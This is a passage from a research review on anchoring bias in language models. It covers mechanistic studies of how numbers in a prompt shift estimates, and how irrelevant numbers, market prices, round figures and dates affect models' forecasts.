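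Knowledge and certainty do not fully explain how much models anchor, however. Reasoning models were less affected in Takenami and colleagues' negotiations, where a model cannot recall the right price from memory. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each responded very differently to the same number depending on where the prompt said it came from. A model that simply resisted changing its estimates would have ignored the number in both cases. But Lou and Sun found persistent anchoring in the stronger GPT models of their time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning ignored the recommended source as thoroughly as the random one, so its low index could reflect a general resistance to changing its estimates.

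The best recent models probably disregard plainly random numbers better than their predecessors, but nobody has measured by how much. The comparison would require a separate set of questions for each model, chosen so that every model is equally uncertain before it sees the anchor. It would also need an anchor clearly labelled as random in the prompt and enough repeated answers to average out the noise. Unless the models are matched for uncertainty, a better-informed model will appear less biased even if it handles uncertainty in the same way. Forecasting questions avoid part of the problem, since a model cannot have memorised the outcome of an event that has not happened.

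## What inside a model makes it anchor

When a model's weights are public, researchers can trace how a number in the prompt affects the computation behind its estimate. The model's answers alone do not show why the number changes the estimate. Researchers have mostly done this tracing with small models from early 2025 or before, so the findings may not carry over to the models people use now. A model's certainty is the best-supported predictor so far of how much it anchors.

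### Certainty and accuracy

In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman tested six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Two were base models, trained only to predict text; two were instruction-tuned; and two were distilled models, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The 50 questions came from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset, and each prompt mentioned an irrelevant slot-machine number before the question.

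For each question, Owusu and Feldman fixed nine candidate answers and calculated how likely the model was to continue the prompt with each one, rather than having it write out an answer. For Gandhi's age at death, the candidates ran from 64, the low anchor, to 79, the high anchor. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an answer with more tokens tends to have a lower probability just because it is longer. Owusu and Feldman corrected for this by averaging the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens. They then rescaled the nine results to add up to 1.

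To measure the anchor's effect, they used the total variation distance:

total variation distance = ½ × the sum, over all candidates, of |probability with the anchor − probability without it|

Here is a made-up example with four candidates:

| Candidate age | Without anchor | After "79" | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 76 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 78 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
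| 79 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The model's certainty, its highest probability without the anchor, is 0.50. The changes add up to 0.40, and the distance is half of that, 0.20. This means that a fifth of the probability has moved to a different answer. The average answer, weighted by probability, rises from 76.1 to 77.2.

In a regression that pooled all 600 observations, distance was 0.037 lower for each standard deviation increase in certainty. It was 0.052 lower when the regression allowed for differences between models and between questions. Accuracy, measured by how far the average unanchored answer was from the truth, had no detectable effect once the regression accounted for certainty. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman repeated the analysis with 99 questions.

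Some of the link between certainty and resistance may be simple arithmetic. Suppose an anchor always multiplies the odds of its own value by 2.7. If that value starts with a probability of 10%, it rises to about 23%, a distance of 0.13. If the model is so sure of another answer that the anchor's value starts at 1%, it rises to less than 3%, a distance of under 0.02. A model can therefore resist an anchor without any mechanism for detecting that the number is irrelevant.

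Research on other kinds of influence supports the role of certainty. *AMEL* (2026) studied how earlier messages in a conversation sway models' yes-or-no judgements. The messages had more effect when a model's answers varied more over ten runs without them (a correlation of 0.47). They still had a smaller effect when the model had given the same answer in all ten runs.

The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a Llama model followed conflicting statements in the prompt on 83% of the questions it had previously got wrong, but on 57% of those it had got right. The mixed results are compatible if models tend to be more certain of the answers they get right, because accuracy would then predict resistance on its own but add nothing once certainty is known.

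Users of commercial models often cannot see these probabilities, but they can ask the model how confident it is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models were more likely to follow misleading information in the prompt when they expressed less confidence. This held even for Gemini, which gave the top confidence rating 91% of the time. But when the instructions emphasised the model's own knowledge, Claude often followed the misleading information while expressing high confidence. Stated confidence is therefore a poorer warning sign than the probabilities.

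Post-training (instruction tuning or distillation) seemed to strengthen the link between certainty and resistance when models were pooled, but the pattern was less consistent in separate regressions for each model. The pooled slope was −0.012 for the two base models, which is indistinguishable from zero, −0.084 for the instruction-tuned models and −0.066 for the distilled ones. In the separate regressions, Llama's slope was −0.055 before instruction tuning and −0.053 after it, while Qwen's went from −0.023 to −0.084. The distilled Qwen model had the flattest slope of all, −0.017. Owusu and Feldman explain that the base models' confidence scales do not line up with each other, so pooling the models hides the link. For Llama, at least, post-training seems to have made certainty easier to compare with that of other models without strengthening its link to resistance.

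High anchors shifted the probabilities more than low ones in all six models, by 0.023 to 0.128, though the difference was statistically significant in only four. The difference was largest at medium certainty. The distance measure ignores direction, so Owusu and Feldman also checked whether the average answer had moved toward the anchor. In the base models, it did so at least 92% of the time. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, it moved toward 86% of the high anchors but only half of the low ones, no better than chance. Some of the measured shift after low anchors is therefore instability rather than anchoring. The distances also depend on the nine candidates the researchers chose, and models that write their answers freely may behave differently.

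People also anchor less when they feel they know the subject. This parallel is measured, although it compares people's reported feelings with a model's probabilities. Owusu and Feldman suggest that models may also trade accuracy against computation, as people do in Lieder and colleagues' theory. That is only an analogy, because these models do the same amount of computation to score a candidate whether or not they are sure, so they cannot save effort by stopping early.

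### Tracing the anchor through the layers

To find out where in a model the anchor acts, researchers have to interfere with the model's computation. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates these lists in successive layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers. In each layer, an attention module copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward module transforms each token's list separately. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer.

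Activation patching takes an activation from one run of the model and inserts it into another. Huang and colleagues used three runs for each question:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the intact prompt, including the anchor, and the researchers save all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of interest, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. This changes the probabilities of the possible answers.
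3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the clean activation for one token at one layer. The closer the probabilities return to those of the clean run, the more that activation matters.

They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. If the noise produces a divergence of 2.0 from the clean run, and restoring the anchor's activation at layer 5 reduces it to 0.5, that activation scores 1.5.

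The team did this for six two-step questions and four priming questions, all of which had already produced anchoring in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the two-step questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and they did not clearly matter more than the ordinary subject words in the question. The model's own reply to the comparison hardly mattered. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly when a model combines neighbouring tokens into units of meaning.

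Ten questions in one model are weak evidence for this. Attention also copies information forward, so by the middle layers the activations at later tokens may already contain the relevant information from the anchor. Restoring the activation at the anchor's position then changes little, even if the anchor still affects the computation elsewhere. The score also reflects how much the answer depends on the anchor's tokens, not whether they move the estimate toward the anchor.

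Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a loosely similar pattern in *CogBias* when they tried to reduce biases by altering activations directly. Reducing judgement biases required strong changes in early layers, while social biases responded to gentle changes in middle layers. But they pooled anchoring with three other judgement biases, including the sunk-cost fallacy, so the result may not hold for anchoring alone.

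The first team compares its finding to selective accessibility. This is another analogy, because the team did not run the model equivalent of the German car experiment, which would test whether a high anchor activates the model's representations of expensive cars.

### Circuits that carry the anchor's effect

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced the connections between a model's components. They made 100 anchoring questions multiple-choice, with nine lettered options that included the correct value and both anchors. The prompt again began with a slot machine, and in the control version a string of X's replaced its number. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

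Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before converting them to probabilities:

m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor option

If m is 2 in the control version and 0.5 with the anchor, the correct option goes from 7.4 times as probable as the anchor option to 1.6 times as probable. The average m fell in all four models, by between 0.12 and 7.10.

The average answers also moved toward the anchors. Because the answer options ran roughly from the low anchor to the high one, these shifts give an approximate anchor index, which was about 0.08 for base Llama, 0.09 for tuned Llama, 0.25 for base Qwen and 0.34 for tuned Qwen. The Qwen models differ from people, who hardly react to numbers they are not asked to consider, although people in the human studies did not see the anchor again among the answer options. The high–low asymmetry did not hold for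 tuned Llama, whose average answer moved further after low anchors than after high ones.

To find the circuit behind the effect, Owusu and colleagues treated each model as a network of components joined by edges that carry information. Testing every edge separately would take too long, so they estimated each edge's importance from how much its signal changes when the anchor appears and how sensitive m is to that signal. They kept the top-ranked edges at their values from the control run and set everything else to its values from the anchored run. For example, if m is 2 in the control run, 0.5 in the anchored run and 1.7 when they keep 5% of the edges this way, those edges recover 1.2 of the 1.5 that m lost, or 80%.

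Edges scored 0.92 to 0.97 on a measure that averages this recovery over circuits of different sizes, while whole components scored 0.60 to 0.71 with the same ranking method. Anchoring therefore does not seem to come from a few biased components that an engineer could remove. In Llama, the important edges were concentrated in the earlier layers, which partly agrees with Huang and colleagues, but in Qwen they were in the middle and later layers.

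The model used much the same circuit for low and high anchors. About two thirds of the top 5% of edges were the same for both, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other. Random sets of edges scored 0.25 to 0.33.

Circuits transferred less reliably between base and tuned models, especially small circuits for low anchors. With 5% of its edges, base Qwen's own circuit recovered 92% of the drop in m, but tuned Qwen's circuit recovered only 29% of that drop. For tuned Llama, the figures were 41% with its own circuit and 17% with the base model's. However, rankings at this size are noisy. Tuned Llama's circuit for high anchors recovered 81% of the effect of low anchors, about twice as much as its circuit for low anchors did. Still, anyone who finds a way to block anchoring in a base model should check that it works after further training.

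These experiments do not show what the circuit computes. It might simply make anything mentioned in the prompt more likely to appear in the answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported this effect in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Putting a random word such as "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made that word more probable as an answer. Words from the context often became 10 to 100 times more probable, usually from a very low starting point. Switching off 3 to 10% of the attention heads, the separate units inside attention modules, removed most of the effect. In *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026), which covered models of 111 million to 13 billion parameters, larger models were more susceptible to random words but less so to false statements.

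Niu and colleagues did not test numerical anchors. If numbers work the same way, an anchor of 79 would make 79 more likely but not 77 or 76, which is closer to copying than to anchoring. Both of Owusu's studies included the anchor among the candidates, so their measures would pick up copying as well. In the multiple-choice version, the model cannot simply repeat "79" because it has to match the number to an option and answer with a letter. Leaving the anchor out of the options would be a simple way to distinguish copying from anchoring.

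### Attributing answers to parts of the prompt

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured the anchor's contribution without looking inside the model. Each prompt had up to four parts: a scene such as a spinner stopping, a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. Including or omitting each part gives 16 possible prompts. The anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure borrowed from the study of voting power, is the average change in an answer's log-probability from adding the anchor to each of the eight combinations of the other parts.

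The study covered six small models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, and every answer from 0% to 100%. High anchors usually raised the average answer. Where the anchors were 10 and 65, the typical shift was about 7 percentage points, roughly a third of the 20 points in the original wheel-of-fortune experiment. But the anchor's Banzhaf value often did not rise with the average answer. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor raised the average answer in all ten comparisons but lowered the anchor's Banzhaf value in eight.

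This mismatch can arise because Valencia-Clavijo averages the Banzhaf value over all 101 answers. If a high anchor adds 1 to the log-probability of "60%" and subtracts 1 from that of "20%", the estimate rises but the average contribution is zero. The average shows whether the anchor made percentages more likely overall, not whether it favoured high ones. Removing the anchor also leaves broken questions such as "higher or lower than ?", and the model's responses to these affect the result. Valencia-Clavijo does not claim to have found an internal mechanism, and the method cannot be used to distinguish between theories of human anchoring.

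### Is anchoring unavoidable?

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue that any model that processes text in order must anchor. One premise is that attention weights, which determine how much one token draws on another, are never negative and sometimes positive. The other is that a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it (causal masking).

According to the argument, when an anchor comes before a question, the question's tokens give the anchor some positive weight in at least one layer, so the model's internal state at the question contains a trace of the anchor. The model computes its answer from that state, so the answer must carry information about the anchor, even if the anchor is irrelevant.

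The conclusion does not follow, because later layers can ignore or cancel the trace. A model whose final layer always produced the answer 42 would satisfy both premises and never anchor. Even if the trace affects the answer, it may not pull the answer toward the anchor. Wu and colleagues define anchoring as an estimate that rises with the anchor, but their proof concerns mutual information, which is positive for any kind of dependence. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, for instance, gpt-oss-120b rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher on 3 to 4% of the questions about invented quantities.

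Their rough estimate of the minimum influence is also too high. They multiply 32 layers by an average attention weight of 0.05 and 2 nats (a unit of information) to get 3.2 nats. But an anchor that is equally likely to be either of two numbers carries only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information, and an answer cannot contain more information about the anchor than that.

The argument also depends little on the order in which a model processes text. In an ordinary prompt, the answer comes after everything else, so the model can use the anchor wherever it appears. A model that read in both directions could use the anchor just as easily.

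Typical reasoning models also write one token at a time and can only look back. But before they answer, they can restate the question, recall relevant facts and work out an estimate, and the final answer can draw on all of this. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the request, and that repeating the whole prompt for models that were not reasoning improved their results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), written reasoning also recovered much of the accuracy that models lose when the answer options come before the text they refer to.

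Models can therefore overcome many of the disadvantages of reading in order, but the anchor stays in their context however long they reason. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), more reasoning made no difference to anchoring in seven models. In Jhang's experiment, however, the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not measurably move toward random numbers. That result is compatible with a tiny unavoidable effect, but it does not support the idea that a large one is built into the architecture.

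Wu and colleagues' tests cannot show whether reading text in order causes anchoring, because all 12 models they tested read that way and there was no comparison group. The models, which include GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. Anchoring rates for the six models they report individually were between 38% and 51%.

Wu and colleagues also used their theory to predict how the anchor's position would affect people. In an experiment with 289 participants, those who saw the anchor before some background information anchored more than those who saw it afterwards. The team reports a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but the averages and standard deviations they give imply a difference of about 0.79, which is above that range. The size of the predicted effect also depends mostly on human data.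 The part of the formula based on language models is only about 0.05, which the team multiplied by a constant of 7 to 11 calibrated on earlier human studies.

In a second experiment, with 175 people, the anchor's position mattered more when participants had to remember six digits instead of two. Position effects have been measured in both people and the 12 models, but the idea that they share a cause is an analogy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge important differences, including that human working memory holds only about four items, a limit these models do not have.

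## Forecasts: stray numbers, market prices, round figures and dates

A tester can judge a model's forecast by waiting for the outcome or by using a standard that does not need one. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used a standard of the second kind by checking whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

### Stray numbers in the prompt

Incoherence is the degree to which a set of stated probabilities breaks the laws of probability. Andrews and Sarkar measure it by treating each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. A combination of bets that makes money whatever happens, known as a Dutch book, exists if and only if the probabilities are incoherent. Their measure is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake.

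Their example concerns a stock's return on the next trading day, in units of its recent standard deviation:

| Event | Model's probability | Bettor's move |
|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | buy a third of a bet |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | buy a third of a bet |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | sell a third of a bet |

The first two events together make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor pays 0.2611 for the first two bets and collects 0.2722 for selling the third. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor wins 1/3 of a unit on one of the first two bets and owes 1/3 on the third. If the return falls outside that range, none of the bets pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111.

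Andrews and Sarkar put 14 such questions to gpt-oss-120b for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, asking each question in a fresh session. The average guaranteed profit was 0.0021, the lowest of the 15 models they tested. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199.

They then added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. One version read "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." In another, the person said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Both notes significantly increased incoherence. The gut-feeling note and a note expressing optimism about the stock had the two largest effects. Across the experiment, irrelevant details multiplied the guaranteed profit by up to about ten.

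The battery level is an irrelevant anchor, but its effect may have little to do with the number. A note saying that the person had drunk coffee that morning also increased incoherence, though it contained no number. The gut feeling comes from a person, so deference could explain part of its effect. Useful information can increase incoherence too. Adding a real news headline about the company had a large effect.

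The measure also does not show whether the answers moved toward 70%. Suppose a model gives an event a 30% chance and its opposite a 70% chance. If a note pulls both answers a fifth of the way toward 70%, they become 38% and 70%. They add up to 108%, so a bettor who sells half a bet on each can guarantee a profit of 0.04. If the note instead pushes the first answer down to 22%, the total is 92% and the guaranteed profit is again 0.04. A model can also anchor without becoming incoherent, for example by raising the chance of a gain from 50% to 60% and lowering the chance of a loss to 40%.

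Detecting anchoring would require comparing the average answers after a battery level of 70% with those after another level, such as 30%. Andrews and Sarkar used only 70% and tested the notes only on gpt-oss-120b. A model that starts out less coherent might react quite differently. Andrews and Sarkar also found that asking gpt-oss-120b about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all of its incoherence, but they did not combine that format with the notes.

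### Market prices and crowd forecasts

Forecasters often have a number that is much more informative than an unrelated one, such as a phone's battery level. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a one-dollar contract implies a probability of roughly 60%. Other informative anchors include the median forecast of a crowd and, when a model predicts a company's profit, the consensus earnings forecast.

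If the market puts an event at 60% and a model's own independent, equally reliable analysis gives 80%, the model should forecast about 70%. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. If the event really has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for copying the market's 60% or sticking with 80%.

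An early experiment, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 questions from a three-month forecasting tournament. After making a forecast, the models received the median of the human forecasters and could revise. The prompt included a reminder that individuals seldom beat the crowd, but that the crowd is sometimes wrong. Receiving the median improved accuracy by 17 to 28%. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still, so the models weighed the two numbers less well than a rule that weights them equally.

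*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a more informative comparison for a system that combines language models with web search. The researchers switched the market price and the search on and off for a set of market questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests models on real events:

| Information available | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither price nor search | 0.116 |
| Price only | 0.103 |
| Search only | 0.085 |
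| Price and search | 0.075 |
| The market price itself, unchanged | 0.096 |

Without search, the model improved when it saw the price, but it would have done better still by copying the price unchanged. With search, it beat the price, so it must have added something of its own. These figures hardly support the report's claim that access to prices greatly reduces the value of search, since search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it. The set has only 76 questions, so small differences mean little.

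Once the outcomes are known, a regression can estimate how much weight the market price should have had. On a harder set of 322 questions from busy markets, each asked at five different dates, the best combination gave about 67% of the weight to the price and 33% to the system's forecast. With a price of 60% and a system forecast of 80%, the combined forecast would be about 67%. The combination scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price alone and 0.126 for the system alone.

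On the ForecastBench questions, the regression gave the market price a weight of only 0.14. But the forecast in that regression had the same score as the version made with access to the price. If it was the same forecast, the price had little new information to add, so the low weight does not show that forecasters should ignore prices.

Some models simply copy the market prices in their prompts. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), examined GPT-4.5, then the best language model on ForecastBench. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median gap between its forecast and the price was half a percentage point.

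Copying market prices earned GPT-4.5 a good score but was not the best strategy, because the prices were typically ten days old by the time forecasts were due, long enough for news to make them obsolete. On 27 June 2025, for example, Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, and the market price for a release that year jumped to between 95 and 99%. A model that copied an older price would have missed this jump.

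In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) compared models' scores on ForecastBench with the score for simply copying the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. On its accuracy index, where higher is better and always saying 50% scores 50, the median run scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. As in the AIA experiment without search, the price helped the models a great deal, but their adjustments to it removed some of the benefit.

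Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they were shown. This overstates how poorly they did, because the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price in the prompts. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 did no better than copying the older price would have.

The best systems may do more than copy market prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) ranks a system from Cassi AI above the median superforecaster on market questions. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. According to Dominus, Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market price's on the due date, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better. Copying the older price could not have achieved that, but neither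 result is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 forecasters tested. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that nobody has checked whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly repackage market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions. The AI system in that test relied heavily on market-based trackers and matched the market's accuracy. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% and the market was in the low 90s, while the AI's forecast had fallen below 90% before it converged. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct call by the superforecasters is weak evidence that the AI gave the market too much weight.

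Models also depart from market prices for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models followed the prices in their prompts closely but seldom gave near-certain probabilities, even when the market did. The AIA report describes similar hedging toward 50%, such as answering 60% when 85% would be right. A tester who looks only at high prices could mistake this hedging for resistance to the anchor. Including low prices helps, because hedging moves those answers up instead of down.

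*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tries to make the weighing explicit by presenting the price to a model as a starting belief, which the model then revises using news and company documents. Real prices are mostly good evidence however the prompt words them, so studies that use them cannot show how a model would handle a bad price. In Jhang's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved almost halfway toward false figures from a supposedly reliable source. A manipulated price might mislead them in the same way.

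### A model's own earlier forecast

A forecaster who revises a prediction as news comes in also starts from an earlier number. If that number acts as an anchor, the updates will be too small. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) tested this by giving models new information and comparing the change in their forecasts with the change in the aggregate human forecast. It found the models' updates inconsistent and often too small.

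Small updates are not necessarily a sign of anchoring, however. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) points out that a good first forecast leaves less room to move. Suppose the evidence eventually justifies 80%. A model that started at 50% has to move 30 points, while one that started at 75% has to move only five. The second model is the better forecaster, but a test that rewards large updates would rank it lower.

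Models can also update too much. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models searched for promising candidates among many combinations and received new data at each step. The first batch of data overwrote most of their initial beliefs. Another model inferred these beliefs from their written reasoning, which is less direct than asking for a probability. The paper's test is also useful for forecasts. A rational forecaster's updates should be unpredictable from the earlier forecast. If forecasts of 80% usually fall at the next update and forecasts of 20% usually rise, the earlier forecasts were too extreme. If high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall, the earlier forecasts were too cautious.

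None of this shows that the earlier number itself keeps a model from revising its forecast enough. Testing that would require giving the model the same old and new evidence twice, once with its earlier forecast and once without it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that removes its current probability from the summary before judging how well new evidence fits each outcome. This precaution keeps the old number from influencing the judgement, but it doesn't test whether the number would otherwise do so.

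Reading several forecasts can also mislead a model. The AIA team had a model read ten independent forecasts of the same event and produce a final one. The final forecasts were less accurate than a simple average of the ten (Brier score 0.117 versus 0.114), and in its reasoning the model tended to give outliers too much weight.

### Round numbers

The claim that models give round numbers too often is easy to confuse with the claim that a round number in a prompt pulls estimates toward it more strongly than a precise one does. The evidence for the first claim is strong, at least when models state their confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that most stated confidence levels are multiples of five between 80 and 100%.

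*Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the probabilities that two models assigned to possible confidence ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama-4-Maverick put 92% of the probability on multiples of five and Qwen3-235B put 94%, although only 21 of the 101 whole numbers in that range are multiples of five. On a scale from 0 to 20, the figures fell to 67% and 70%. The study suggests that models favour round numbers because they are common in training text. These ratings describe confidence in answers to factual questions, so the rates for forecasts may differ.

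People also round numbers, including financial analysts when they forecast earnings. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that speakers use round numbers to signal that they are approximating, and listeners understand this. A model that outputs 70% may therefore be following the same convention, and its answer is not wrong just because it is round.

Rounding also reduces accuracy only slightly. Rounding to the nearest five points changes a forecast by at most 2.5 points. If the forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, this adds at most 0.025², or about 0.0006, to the expected Brier score. The average increase is about 0.0002 if the unrounded forecasts are evenly spread. GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters on ForecastBench by 0.02, about a hundred times that average.

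Rounding does more harm to forecasts of rare events and to coherence. Reporting a 1% risk as 5% adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, but someone using that forecast to buy insurance would overestimate the risk fivefold. Rounding to the nearest five points can also give a bettor a guaranteed profit of up to 0.025, about 12 times gpt-oss-120b's average in the Dutch-book study. Andrews and Sarkar avoided this problem by asking for four decimal places. Telling models to avoid round numbers does not seem to improve accuracy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found no significant gain from doing so.

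The second claim, that round anchors have a stronger effect, does not follow from this. If models respond to numbers as people do, precise anchors are more likely to have the stronger effect. A crowd forecast of 52% looks calculated, while 50% could mean that nobody knows. Clustering in a model's answers cannot show which kind of anchor has more effect, and it makes copying harder to measure, because a model that often answers 70% without an anchor will often match an anchor of 70% by coincidence. A fair test would use round and precise anchors equally far from the unanchored answer and measure how far the answers move instead of counting exact matches.

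Jhang tested whether an unusual response scale stops models from repeating numbers in the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 13, a probability of 80% becomes 10.4, so a model cannot answer by repeating "80". The questions required models to combine several percentages. Suppose 10% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result has the condition is 50%, so a model that repeats the 90% is off by 40 percentage points.

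In an exploratory experiment, unusual scales looked promising for one small model. Qwen3-8B's answers matched a number in the text 44% of the time on the 0–100 scale and 9% of the time on the 0–13 scale, and its average error fell from 33 points to 21. Jhang then ran a preregistered test on four models, with 128 answers per scale:

| Response scale | Answers with an exact match | Change in average error |
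|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 40 of 128 | – |
| 0 to 13 | 1 of 128 | +6.8 points |
| 0 to 15 | 2 of 128 | +6.8 points |

The exact matches almost disappeared, but the answers became less accurate. When Jhang converted all the answers to percentages and counted those close to a number in the text, the scales made no detectable difference. The models may have kept using the same values in converted form. When the questions gave counts of people instead of percentages, the error rose even more, by 8 points on the 0–13 scale and 12 on the 0–15 scale.

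The percentages in these questions were information that the models needed, so the experiment is weak evidence about irrelevant anchors. A small pilot did test irrelevant anchors. When GPT-4o mini gave several estimates per question, the gap between its answers after high and low anchors shrank from 3.3 points on the 0–100 scale to 0.9 on the 0–13 scale. But the pilot had only four questions per condition, far too few to justify recommending an unusual scale that made answers worse in the larger test.

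### Dates, deadlines and remembered outcomes

The year in a date may affect a forecast by acting as a stray number, a deadline may pull an estimate of when something will happen toward itself, and a date may help a model recall the outcome.

The major forecasting experiments do little to isolate the effect of a stray year in the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar included real dates in their prompts but never varied them, so we can't tell from their results whether the dates mattered. A suitable test would tell the model that a year came from a random-number generator, as Jhang did with other quantities, and then ask when some event will happen. The year should be unrelated to the event, since even the date on a document can reveal how old its information is.

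Deadlines raise a different problem because they often carry relevant information. Someone who asks whether a product will launch by December probably thinks that December is a realistic date. To measure a deadline's effect, a tester could ask a model whether an event will happen by 2028 in one group of runs and by 2036 in another, then ask for the most likely year in both. If the median answers are 2031 and 2033, the anchor index is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. Some of that difference could be a reasonable inference from the question, unless the prompt says that the deadline was chosen at random. ForecastBench can't be used to measure this effect because its questions ask only for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

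The date a question settled can also give away its answer. If a question about whether something will happen by December settled in May, the event has probably happened. When the AIA researchers tested their system on past questions, they showed it the deadline originally posted, not the date the market settled.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) tested memory more directly in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could also answer "unknown". The combined probability it gave to "up" and "down" measures how strongly it seems to remember the outcome. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a large government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The stock rose by roughly 318% that day.

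The model's apparent recall was substantial for dates before its training data ended in December 2023 and fell almost to zero afterwards. When Gao and colleagues had it predict returns from news headlines, an increase of one standard deviation in recall strengthened the relationship between its predictions and actual returns by about 32%. For predictions of companies' capital spending, the same increase strengthened the relationship by about 12%.

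This relationship between recall and predictive power disappeared in data from after the training cutoff, as expected if memory caused it. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because recall was close to zero for almost every company in those data, so the regression had little variation in recall to measure. Stronger evidence is that the model's answers to the question without a headline predicted returns by themselves, but only where its apparent recall was strong.

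Remembered outcomes can hide anchoring, just as known answers to quiz questions can. A remembered value could also act as an anchor. A model whose training data ended when interest rates were at 4% might keep its forecasts near 4% long after rates have changed. Gao and colleagues' method cannot detect this because they ask the model for the direction of a change, not for a remembered value.

Telling a model to ignore information does not work reliably. Gao and colleagues cite work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models still recalled economic figures after instructions to respect a historical cutoff date. Jhang tested outcomes given in the prompt instead of remembered ones, using everyday situations. Models received a situation and its outcome, then estimated how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand. When told to set the outcome aside, four of the tested configurations gave it a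 lower probability than they had when the prompt left it out. They may have overcorrected, though Jhang notes that the wording or earlier exposure to the public test questions could also explain the result.

Web search can leak outcomes even if the model has no memory of them. A search about Google's stock may return an article that mentions a price from after the forecast date. The AIA team estimated that this affected about 1.65% of its search results, and removing every suspicious result barely changed the system's score. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, argues that no claim of matching superforecasters has yet been tested rigorously enough to rule out leaks or chance.

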